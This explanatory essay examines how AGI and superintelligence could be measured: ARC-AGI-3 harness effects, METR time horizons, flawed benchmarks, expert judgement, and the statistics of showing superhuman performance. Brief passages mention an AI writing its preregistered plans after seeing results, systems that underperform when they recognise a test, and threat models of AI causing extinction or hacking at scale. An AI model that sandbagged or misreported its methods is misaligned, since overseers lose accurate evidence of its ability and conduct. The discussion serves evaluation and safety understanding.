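Still, ARC Prize's records make the estimate plausible. People who didn't finish a game would still get credit for the levels they completed, which would raise the average score above 42 per cent, the share who finished. But people who finished in more moves than the median would lose credit. momom2 roughly estimated from the paper's graphs that the human average was between 40 and 80 per cent.

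Both figures can be right because they measure different things. If ten people try the same ten games and four of them finish each game, humans have finished 100 per cent of the games, but the average person has finished only 40 per cent.

The 48 per cent average probably reflects patience as well as ability, so it may also understate what people could do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20, and $5 is a small reward for persisting with a confusing puzzle.

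Astra would probably have passed if the pass mark were the average tester's score, even with its lower score of 62.7 per cent. That score is from private games, which are harder for people than the public ones, so the average person would probably score below 48 per cent on them. A score of 100 per cent requires matching the median successful player on every level, which hardly any individual would do.

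### Why one model scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations using OpenAI's own method. The scores below are for different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before each move.

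| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort on the standard harness, and it was cheaper and faster to run. Most of the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent therefore has to do with memory, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the ten-domain test.

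OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from only a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

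ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. On a version of another game, this harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on yet another game, Opus 4.6 scored zero with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness can contain so much human insight into particular games that the resulting score reveals little about the model. This argument is weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which weren't designed for these games and are available to any developer.

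According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that it used a standardised setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is the right choice for comparing companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large jump.

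The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize, however, believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. It now publishes both scores. It also tested Astra with a third harness that let it write and run programs, and Astra wrote a maze solver. Comparing those results with the human ones would be unfair, because the people had no computer or even a notepad.

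Another difference, which is harder to remove, is that people saw a coloured picture while a model reads the board as text containing 4,096 cell values. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize has answered this kind of objection by saying that models can solve the games from the same text when they have a suitable strategy. But a good harness may help partly by turning the cell values into objects, so the Duke result doesn't fully separate perception from reasoning. If perception was the main obstacle, the very low scores of early 2026 were weaker evidence of bad reasoning than they seemed.

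When ARC Prize released the human records, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. These statements are consistent because failing such a test is stronger evidence against AGI than passing it is for AGI.

ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Few people could do well at either. If ARC Prize builds such tests, it may have to give up the principle that its tasks are easy for humans. That principle is the clearest reason for saying that a machine that fails the tasks isn't AGI.

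### Measuring jobs by the time people need

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses tasks that look more like paid work, most of them in software. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

METR pays people with relevant skills to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no successful attempt to time, it estimates. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, on which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. A simple version of the curve is

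*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is one half.

Suppose that *b* is 1 and a model's horizon is eight hours. The model would then succeed at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. An employer who gave it a day's work because its horizon was eight hours would see it fail half the time.

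In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Once a model completes nearly everything, the horizon, where it succeeds half the time, lies beyond most of the tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If a set has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, a model with an even chance on each would complete at least four about 19 per cent of the time, and could look much stronger than it was. Adding long tasks is slow and expensive,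 since timing ten people on a 40-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. A programmer who maintains a piece of software may take minutes to fix a fault that would take a skilled newcomer all afternoon. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, uses the ARC-AGI-2 results of 407 volunteers. It uses solution times from about a minute and a half (the 10th percentile) to 20 minutes (the 90th). A model's time horizon can therefore be longer or shorter depending on whose time the testers use.

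A time horizon has a practical meaning that a puzzle score lacks, but it doesn't measure generality. A model could have a horizon of several days on software tasks and still be unable to do a five-minute task that depends on sight or on dealing with people.

### Bad questions, leaked answers and full marks

Careful scoring can't make up for errors in a benchmark's questions. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, to address errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

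SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real software bugs, using automated tests to check their solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected some correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 138 made up 27.6 per cent of the set, so at least 16 per cent of all the problems had faulty tests. When a model solves about 80 per cent of the problems, most of its remaining failures may therefore be due to faulty tests.

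Models may also have been trained on the test or on something very like it. ARC Prize keeps its official test items private, but when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model used ARC's colour coding in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. The prompt presented the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or its colour coding.

This is strong evidence that the training data contained ARC material, though not that it contained the private items. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could gain an advantage without those items. The developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones, until little in the private set is new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the private games unlike the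 public ones.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and could see the test data while it was building its o3 model, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Outsiders can't easily rule out that OpenAI trained on the problems, though access alone doesn't prove that it did.

Even a sound benchmark loses its value as scores approach the maximum. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, missing one of the 43 problems in the corrected version. It later solved that problem too, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A stronger model could score no higher than Astra there, so the tier can no longer measure how much stronger it is.

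A high score may also fail to carry over to real work. Science News describes a study in which GPT-4 seemed to diagnose patients better than doctors did, and more detailed research in which comparable models did far worse than doctors under realistic conditions. David Rein of METR told the magazine that the benchmarks companies report can reasonably compare models with each other, but "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world". Newer models may do better with patients, but there is still reason for caution because an exam question supplies the relevant facts that a doctor has to find out.

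Astra's launch showed how little one benchmark may predict another. According to TNW, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but the two tied on the Intelligence Index, a combination of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Astra did better than Sol on long pieces of knowledge work and worse on banking support and scientific programming. Within days, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra shared first place.

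Small differences between published scores deserve even less trust. TNW reports that Fortune found OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the run.

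### Mollick's judgement without a score

An expert can also give a model real work and judge the results. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, did this with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this definition excludes most actual jobs, which involve more than computer work. He judged Fable to be "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

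Some of the work impressed him without reservation. From a single prompt, Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions he knew of, and wrote six games suited to its few light-up keys. It also made a short film entirely in code, which he thought was at the level of a human expert using the same method.

Fable's results on other projects were uneven. Mollick asked it for a website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable read Auden's published criticism and covered all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish, and Fable did not identify either problem until he complained.

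Mollick also asked Fable for original research. Fable found that new company registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same percentage when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the question important and the design clever. But the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had told Fable to register its methods publicly before starting, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

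Benchmarks with fixed answers would miss most of these faults. A marking program could confirm that the website worked and the statistics were correct, but not that the site was dull or the paper far too long. Mollick himself wasn't sure whether the website's problems came from Fable's weakness, a difference in taste or his failure to say what he wanted.

His method also has gaps. He chose the tasks, had early access to the model, and was usually the only human judge. He stopped the business project before Fable had tried to run the company it had planned, so he could judge only the plan. And although his definition refers to experts, he compared the business plan with the work of MBA students and the research paper with that of second-year doctoral students. Work that beats a student's may still be worse than most experts'. A stricter experiment would give Fable and working specialists the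 same assignments and have judges rate the results without knowing who produced them.

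## Why might superintelligence be easier to verify than AGI?

Mollick's verdict that Fable was "almost" AGI depended on comparing it with "most human experts". If Fable had done every assignment better than anyone alive, it would not have mattered which experts he meant. Some writers conclude that superintelligence, though presumably harder to build than AGI, would be easier to verify, because people would have fewer choices to argue over if a machine beat everyone.

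### Four comparisons on one table

Let *s*(*x*, *t*) be the score of *x* on task *t*, where *x* can be a person, a group or a machine *M*, and higher scores are better. A claim that a machine has reached or passed human level could mean any of four things.

1. The machine matches at least one human on every task. There is some person *h* for whom *s*(*M*, *t*) ≥ *s*(*h*, *t*) on every task *t*.
2. The machine matches the median human on each task. On every task *t*, *s*(*M*, *t*) is at least the median of everyone's scores.
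3. The machine beats every human on every task. For every person *h* and every task *t*, *s*(*M*, *t*) > *s*(*h*, *t*).
4. The machine beats all humans working together. On every task *t*, *s*(*M*, *t*) > *s*(*H*, *t*), where *H* is the whole of humanity, organised as well as possible.

In comparison 1, the machine must match the same person on every task. If the person could change from task to task, the machine would only have to equal the worst human performance on each one, so the comparison would test very little.

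In this example, the world has three people, three tasks and four machines. The scores are invented, and each machine has the same number as the comparison it illustrates.

| | Translation | Programming | Negotiation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 1 | 9 | 4.3 |
| All three together | 11 | 12 | 9 | 10.7 |
| Machine 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
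| Machine 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The median score on each task is 3. Machine 1 does everything at least as well as Ana, so it meets comparison 1, but it fails comparison 2 because its 2 for negotiation is below the median. Machine 2 is above the median on every task, but it doesn't match any one person, because each of the three is far better than it at their speciality. One company could therefore call Machine 1 human-level because it can replace Ana, and a rival could reject the claim because the machine negotiates worse than most people, and both would have their facts right.

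Machine 2 is better than the median person at every task, but its average score is lower than everybody's. This can happen when people specialise. The median translator in the table is Chloe, who specialises in negotiation, so a machine can beat her at translation without being very good at it.

Machine 3 beats each person at each task, so it also meets the first two comparisons. It still loses to the three people together at translation and programming, where they can divide the work and check each other's work for mistakes. At negotiation, the group does no better than Chloe alone, since only one of them can do the talking. Machine 4 beats the group at every task, so it must also beat each member, provided the group can leave a task to whoever does it best.

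### What beating everyone removes

To beat every person at a task, a machine has to beat the best human score, which doesn't depend on who counts as typical. A machine that does this has also beaten typical adults, graduates, trained specialists and any other group a critic might prefer, because leaving people out of the comparison can lower the best score but never raise it.

The median is much less stable. If Ben leaves the imaginary world, the remaining translation scores are 9 and 3, and the median rises from 3 to 6. Machine 2 then fails, although it translates as well as before. Machine 3 passes with or without Ben.

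Beating everyone on every task also makes it unnecessary to choose a rule for combining scores, because any rule that rewards better results will put the winner first. Whether Ana or Machine 2 is better overall does depend on the rule. Ana has the higher average, 4.3 to 4, but if only the lowest score counts, Machine 2 wins by 4 to 1. Machine 3's weighted average is 10 whatever the weights, and nobody else's can exceed 9. It also has the highest minimum and the highest geometric mean, and it wins any count of tasks passed.

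Comparison 3 requires only that somebody can tell who did better on each task, so nobody needs to convert scores in different fields to a common scale.

If superintelligence means beating every human at every task, testers don't have to choose which people to compare the machine with or how to weight the tasks. A definition of AGI could also require success at every task, as comparisons 1 and 2 do. But many people would reject such a strict rule for AGI, because a machine that failed at one task could still do most people's jobs, and a more lenient rule might count that machine as AGI. Strict and lenient rules give the same verdict on a machine that beats everyone at every task.

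Such a machine also meets every weaker definition of AGI that uses the same tasks and test conditions. It outperforms the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and is above every percentile in the Levels of AGI scheme. It meets the definition in OpenAI's charter whether "humans" means average or excellent practitioners. The people who disagreed about GPT-6 Astra would have much less reason to disagree about this machine.

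They could still disagree if their definitions require something besides good results. Joscha Bach might not call a machine intelligent if it had to read the whole internet first. A tester could partly address his objection by including fast learning among the tasks, but Bach might still object to how the machine had learned everything else.

This advantage also applies only when a machine passes comparison 3. A machine that beats everyone at everything is AGI by almost any standard, but one that fails by losing to a single champion at a single task could be AGI or far from it.

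This advantage comes from the comparison, whichever name people use. *Keep the Future Human* treats "full" AGI as another name for "super-human general-purpose AI" and reserves "superintelligence" for something beyond that. An earlier issue of *One Useful Thing*, Mollick's newsletter, described AGI as "a machine that beats humans at every possible task". Under that definition, AGI is the same thing as superintelligence, so it is equally easy to verify.

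Glenn Lockwood, who writes about high-performance computing, is unconvinced that the higher threshold helps. He says superintelligence, like the Turing test, is easy to define but hard to assess concretely. His doubt is about measurement, whereas the argument that beating everyone is a clearer threshold is mainly about vagueness. That argument assumes people already have a list of tasks and agree on the scores.

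### What "virtually all" and "greatly" bring back

Taken literally, comparison 3 is impossible to meet if the tasks include noughts and crosses, because two careful players always draw. Yudkowsky (2016) allows for this in *Superintelligent* by requiring a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either better than all humans by a significant margin or "optimal", meaning that nothing could do better.

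This exception barely weakens the argument. A machine that sometimes ties with people but never loses to them can't rank below them under any rule that rewards better results. However, the tester has to know that the score is the highest possible. A computer can establish this for noughts and crosses by checking every possible game, but full marks in an exam may only mean that the exam was too easy.

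Definitions that require a machine to win at "virtually all" tasks, as Bostrom's later one does, are harder to apply. Suppose a machine beats everyone at 19 out of 20 tasks, or 95 per cent, and loses only at negotiation. Another tester lists ten kinds of negotiation separately, from pay to peace treaties, and the machine loses at all of them, so it wins at only 19 out of 29 tasks, or 66 per cent. If the definition requires winning at every task, the machine fails on both lists. If it requires winning at "virtually all" of them, the machine probably passes on the first list and fails on the second, so someone has to decide how finely to divide the work and how much each part counts.

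Even so, a small loss may not matter much. Suppose Machine 3 scored 8 for negotiation, one point behind Chloe. If negotiation gets a share *w* of the weight and the other two tasks split the rest equally, the machine averages 10 − 2*w* and Chloe averages 2 + 7*w*. Chloe comes out ahead only if *w* is more than about 89 per cent, and hardly anyone would weight negotiation that heavily. If the machine scored 0 for negotiation, she would be ahead once *w* passed about 47 per cent. Anyone who announces a superintelligence "with exceptions" should therefore report how badly it does at the exceptions.

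"Greatly exceeds" brings back the question of margin. To say that one player is better than another, a tester only has to put them in order, but to say that one is *much* better, the tester needs a unit. Chess has one. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, describes the Elo system, which rates chess players on a single scale. A lead of *d* points predicts an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

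per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64 per cent, and one who is 400 points ahead about 91 per cent. Even then, someone must choose how many points count as "greatly". Most work has no comparable scale, and it is hard to say what it would mean to write obituaries twice as well as the best obituarist.

AI Futures avoids a fixed number by requiring superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional. But testers then have to identify the median professional, which is one of the steps they could skip if superintelligence only had to beat every human.

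OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, also focuses mainly on the size of the lead. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could change over time. They want AI companies to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

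Perplexity can rank models on one scale. But a model's lead over people at predicting text doesn't measure its lead at running a laboratory, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be and who would check that companies respected it.

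Even the strictest wording leaves two of the original choices to make, the task set and the test conditions. The task set matters because a machine could beat everyone at everything done on a screen and still be unable to mend a pipe. Test conditions can reverse the result on a single task. A translator with a year to spend on one poem may beat a machine that gets a single attempt, but lose if she has an hour and the machine can make a thousand attempts and submit the best.

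### The argument from chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from the history of chess in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online material for their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They write that nobody could name the exact day computers began to play "human-level" chess, but that day had passed by the time computers could crush the world champion.

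They mostly avoid the terms "human-level intelligence" and "AGI" because each could mean several things. AGI might mean a machine with whatever ability let humans build a civilisation, or one good enough for people to argue seriously about whether it is smarter than they are. They find "superhuman" and "superintelligent" more useful, and define them separately.

Yudkowsky and Soares define superhuman AI as clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still win at a few tasks. They define superintelligent AI as so far ahead that no individual or real group of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. Applying these definitions therefore requires judging which exceptions are tolerable for the first and what is practically important for the second. Yudkowsky and Soares call both definitions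 "very rough", but good enough for their book's argument.

The history of chess supports the view that superhuman ability is easier to verify than human-level ability. AI Impacts estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human, so the date they reached "human level" depends on which human is the standard. Today a phone app can play at grandmaster level, according to Stafford, and the best engines easily outplay the best humans. People with very different standards can therefore agree that computers are better.

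But the point at which computers passed the best human players wasn't sharp either. Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, in a match he says "nobody remembers" (Fortune, 2018), and lost the rematch in 1997. AI Impacts puts the crossing point in 2006, nine years after the rematch. During those years an informed person could reasonably have doubted that computers were better than every human, but the doubt disappeared as the computers' lead grew. Chess is therefore good evidence that people eventually agree that a machine is superhuman, but weaker evidence that they can agree on when it became so.

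Chess was also an easy case because the rules decide whether a game is won or drawn, so nobody has to judge the result. But success at one task is weak evidence of ability at others. Kasparov had thought that the day a machine beat the strongest player would be "the dawn of artificial intelligence", but he later described Deep Blue as about as intelligent as an alarm clock.

### Altman's three jobs

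In December 2025, Sam Altman proposed on the *Big Technology* podcast that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence. He thought OpenAI had made a mistake by never defining AGI, and he didn't want to repeat it. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he proposed calling a system superintelligent when it could do a better job than any person, even one with help from AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large scientific laboratory.

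This is comparison 3 with real jobs instead of a long list of tasks. Each job combines many abilities, such as planning over years, judging people and explaining decisions, so a machine with only one talent should fail. Altman joins the jobs with "or", so it's unclear whether the machine must be better at all three or just one. A machine that ran laboratories brilliantly but couldn't handle a legislature would pass on one reading and fail on the other.

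The jobs also differ in how much people agree on what counts as doing them well. Shareholders can at least look at profits, and scientists can look at discoveries. But voters disagree about what a good president would do and which past presidents were good, so a machine could outperform every past president by one party's standards and fail badly by the other's.

The condition that people may have help from AI seems to come from chess as well. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Altman described how computers first lost to people, then beat them, and then lost to people and computers playing together. His test is for a further stage, when a person adds nothing useful to what the machine can do alone.

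Letting the person use AI is sensible, but the condition needs to specify which AI. If a chief executive can consult the system being tested, she can follow its advice on everything and do about as well as it does. The system would then win only if she overruled it at the wrong moments or slowed it down. If she has to use an older system, the result depends on how old it is.

In September 2025 Altman also told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI able to make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence, Fortune (2025) reports. This marker is much easier to satisfy than the three jobs. Mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer that checked far more cases than they could have checked by hand, and no one thought the computer was superintelligent.

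By February 2026 Altman was again using chief executives and top scientists as the comparison for superintelligence. Outlook Business' *By 2028, More of the World's Intellectual Capacity* reports that he told a summit in India that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. That month he also called AGI "pretty close", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, although two months earlier he had proposed agreeing that AGI had already gone by. His test for superintelligence changed less than his account of whether AGI had arrived, which gives some support to the view that the higher threshold is easier to discuss clearly.

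### Learning to beat everyone

Goldfeder and colleagues base their alternative to AGI, superhuman adaptable intelligence, on the possibility that a machine could beat people at anything without having learned everything in advance.

In the notation used for the four comparisons, let *s*(*M*, *t*, *τ*) be the machine's score on task *t* after a period of training *τ*. For every human task, there must be some *τ* after which the machine scores higher than any human. This definition keeps the main advantage of comparison 3, which is that nobody has to choose a typical human. It also doesn't require one machine that is already the best at everything, which Goldfeder and colleagues think is impossible with limited resources.

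But unless the definition limits *τ*, a machine that needed a thousand years to master each trade would qualify. Goldfeder and colleagues propose ranking systems by how fast they learn, which works on a single task but doesn't establish how fast a system must learn to qualify. Ranking systems across several tasks may also require weighting the tasks. If one system takes a day to surpass everyone at chess and a year at translation, while another takes a month for each, which learns faster depends on how much each task counts.

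The definition also leaves open whether the superhuman system has to be a single machine. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists, and write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. A training method might produce a superhuman system for any task on request, with each system useless at everything else. The method would meet the definition, but people who expect one machine that is better than them at everything might not consider a collection of specialists superintelligent.

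Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't say how to decide which tasks are important, and leave this to others. They also object to using human performance as the benchmark for progress, but their definition requires the system to exceed humans, so a tester would still need to know how well the best humans do.

### Groups of people and limits on time

For large projects, beating every individual can be easy. No one person can design, build and certify an airliner, so a machine that produced a mediocre one by itself would outperform every individual, even though Boeing makes better airliners. Comparison 4 is therefore the relevant one for such work.

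Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, turned this comparison into a scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time *t* per task. For example, a one-second AGI would have to be better than most experts at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at diagnosing patients or sitting exams, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing a new operating system.

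Ngo describes superhuman machines by adding a number of people, *n*, to the definition. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans working together on the task for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year.

As with beating everyone, getting the highest rating on the scale implies the lower ones for the same tasks. If a machine does a set of tasks better than eight billion people can in a year, it also does them better than a hundred people can in a week, as long as people do no worse with more time and more colleagues. A machine that falls short of the highest rating still gets an informative result, whereas one that fails comparison 3 gets only a "no".

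Ngo expects machines to become superhuman at short tasks first. He predicts that the first 100-minute AGI will be far better than any human at one-minute tasks. If he is right, the order in which machines pass the thresholds would give some warning of what comes next.

Ngo's definition specifies how long the humans get, which most definitions don't, but he sets aside how many copies of the machine may run and for how long. He expects this to matter little, because the usual obstacle is whether a machine can do a task at all. The basic definition also uses the word "most" twice, so a tester would have to weight the tasks and count the experts.

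One reader of Ngo's post pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer in one second some questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI of the time, using intuitions he had built up over many years. The task takes one second if the clock starts when Witten hears the question, but decades if his preparation counts. Ngo replied that testing a machine on one expert's private specialism isn't a fair comparison, and that a month of original research should count as a one-month task. That seems reasonable, but it means the definition also has to specify what people may know before they start.

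Another reader objected that some of the most important things people do, such as learning to be a surgeon, take longer than a year. A machine might do every existing job but be unable to learn a new profession. It could be a one-year AGI by Ngo's account, but people would still have an advantage whenever new kinds of work appeared.

No one can set all of humanity to work on a test for a year. Yudkowsky suggests a more practical sign that a machine has surpassed groups as well as individuals. No person or group should be able to say in advance whether its estimates will be too high or too low. A superintelligence would still make mistakes, for example when estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, because nobody can count them exactly. But if people could reliably predict that its estimates were 10 per cent too low, they would have information that the machine lacked.

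### Would anyone notice in time?

People may recognise an indisputable threshold only after crossing it has had consequences. In chess, several years passed between a machine's first defeat of a champion and general agreement that machines were better players, and the delay did no harm. A machine that could run companies, carry out research or break into computer systems could do much more in that time.

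Yudkowsky and Soares call superintelligence, their own preferred term, "plausibly overkill" because they think an AI could cause human extinction without being that far ahead of people. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that arguments about machine intelligence might stop because the answer has become obvious, or because there is no one left to argue. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that most problems in controlling AI should appear before full superintelligence, and that people should try to name the particular ability that causes each problem.

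The best reply follows that advice and applies the same comparison to one task at a time, so nobody has to wait until a machine beats everyone at everything. For example, testers could ask whether a machine finds flaws in software better than any human expert. They wouldn't have to define a typical human or decide how to combine results from different tasks, and they could have an answer years before the machine could write a good novel. A government could require precautions for machines that have any of a short list of such abilities.

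However, someone would have to choose the list, and even a single superhuman ability may appear too late to serve as a warning. A machine only as good as a competent hacker could do more damage than the best hacker alive if its owner ran ten thousand copies. The threshold for that danger is well below the best human, so it again matters which people the machine is compared with.

OpenAI also proposes to act before AI reaches the highest level of capability. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing. This would answer the objection if the first threshold came early enough, but OpenAI hasn't yet said where it would be.

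## What would it take to show that a machine beats every human at every task?

If a company claimed that its machine beat every human at every task, a critic could refute the claim by finding one person who beat the machine at one task, under the agreed conditions and often enough to rule out luck. The company couldn't prove its claim by listing successes, because even a million wins would leave out the tasks that nobody has tried. A loss can also understate the machine's ability, since a system that recognises a test may underperform.

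A weaker claim is easier to support. The definition of superhuman AI in If Anyone Builds It, for example, allows the machine to lose at a few tasks. Testers could check whether a machine meets this definition by sampling tasks and using simple statistics to work out how much the sample can establish.

### What 1,000 wins establish

Suppose that testers draw *n* tasks at random from an agreed set, and the machine beats the best human at all of them. Let *p* be the share of tasks in the whole set at which it would lose. The machine wins a randomly drawn task with probability 1 − *p*, so it wins all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers can then work out how large *p* could be before a perfect record became implausible. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the limit is the value of *p* that gives a perfect record only a 5 per cent chance:

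(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 wins, the limit on the share of tasks at which people could still be better than the machine is about 0.3 per cent, or up to about 300 tasks in a set of 100,000. Lowering the limit to one task in a million would take about three million wins. If the machine lost one of its 1,000 tasks, the limit would rise only to about 0.47 per cent, but that loss would refute the claim that it beats every human at every task.

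The 95 per cent means that if the machine would lose at more than 0.3 per cent of tasks, it would win 1,000 in a row less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true share of losses is below 0.3 per cent.

The rule works only if there is an agreed set of tasks to draw from, because *p* is a share of that set. A thousand wins at randomly chosen programming tasks put no limit on how often the machine would lose at negotiation. The rule does not apply if the company picks 1,000 tasks it expects the machine to win. The tasks must also vary. If the set has ten kinds of task in a hundred versions each, and a machine that can do one version can do them all, then 1,000 wins count as only ten, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. Agreeing on a set therefore raises the problem of task distributions again, although nobody has to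 choose a typical human.

Majumdar makes the stronger claim that no finite record of tests can settle whether a system is general for every possible distribution of tasks. As in his fragility result, he gives a share *ε* of the total weight to a task that the system fails, so *n* random draws miss it with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. But this probability shrinks quickly as *n* grows. If *ε* is 5 per cent, 300 draws would miss the task about twice in ten million attempts, so a large sample would almost certainly expose the failure. Testers will still struggle to distinguish a failure rate just above the permitted level from one just below it, and they can easily miss failures rarer than about three in *n*.

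### How good is the best person alive?

The calculation also assumes that the testers know how well the best human does at each task. This is much harder to find out than how well a typical person does.

Suppose skill at some task follows a bell curve, with about two-thirds of people within one standard deviation of the average. If testers measure 100 people chosen at random, the sample's median will usually be within a quarter of a standard deviation of the population's median. The best of the 100 should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the best of 8 billion people should be about 6.4. The best person in the sample is therefore closer to an average person than to the best person alive.

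On an exam with an average score of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the best of 100 people would be expected to score about 750 and the best of 8 billion about 1,140. A machine that scored 800 would beat everyone in most samples of 100, but about 11 million of the 8 billion would outscore it.

Recruiting experts only partly solves the problem. If the testers drew their 100 people at random from the top 1 per cent, the best of them would be about as good as the best of 10,000 ordinary people, or roughly 3.9 standard deviations above the average. Nearly half a million people would be better than that. A baseline of 100 experts therefore understates the human limit unless the group includes the very best.

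No profession has 8 billion practitioners, but if one has a million, the best of them should be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average practitioner, still almost twice as far above average as the best of 100.

These figures assume a bell curve, and a sample of 100 people can't show whether the curve still fits at one in a billion. If a few people are many times as productive as their colleagues, as Shockley found among researchers, the best person may be further ahead than the curve predicts. If a task has a maximum score that many people can reach, the best person may be no better than the best of 100. So the calculation is a good reason to suspect that a baseline is too low, but testers can't use it to work out how much to add.

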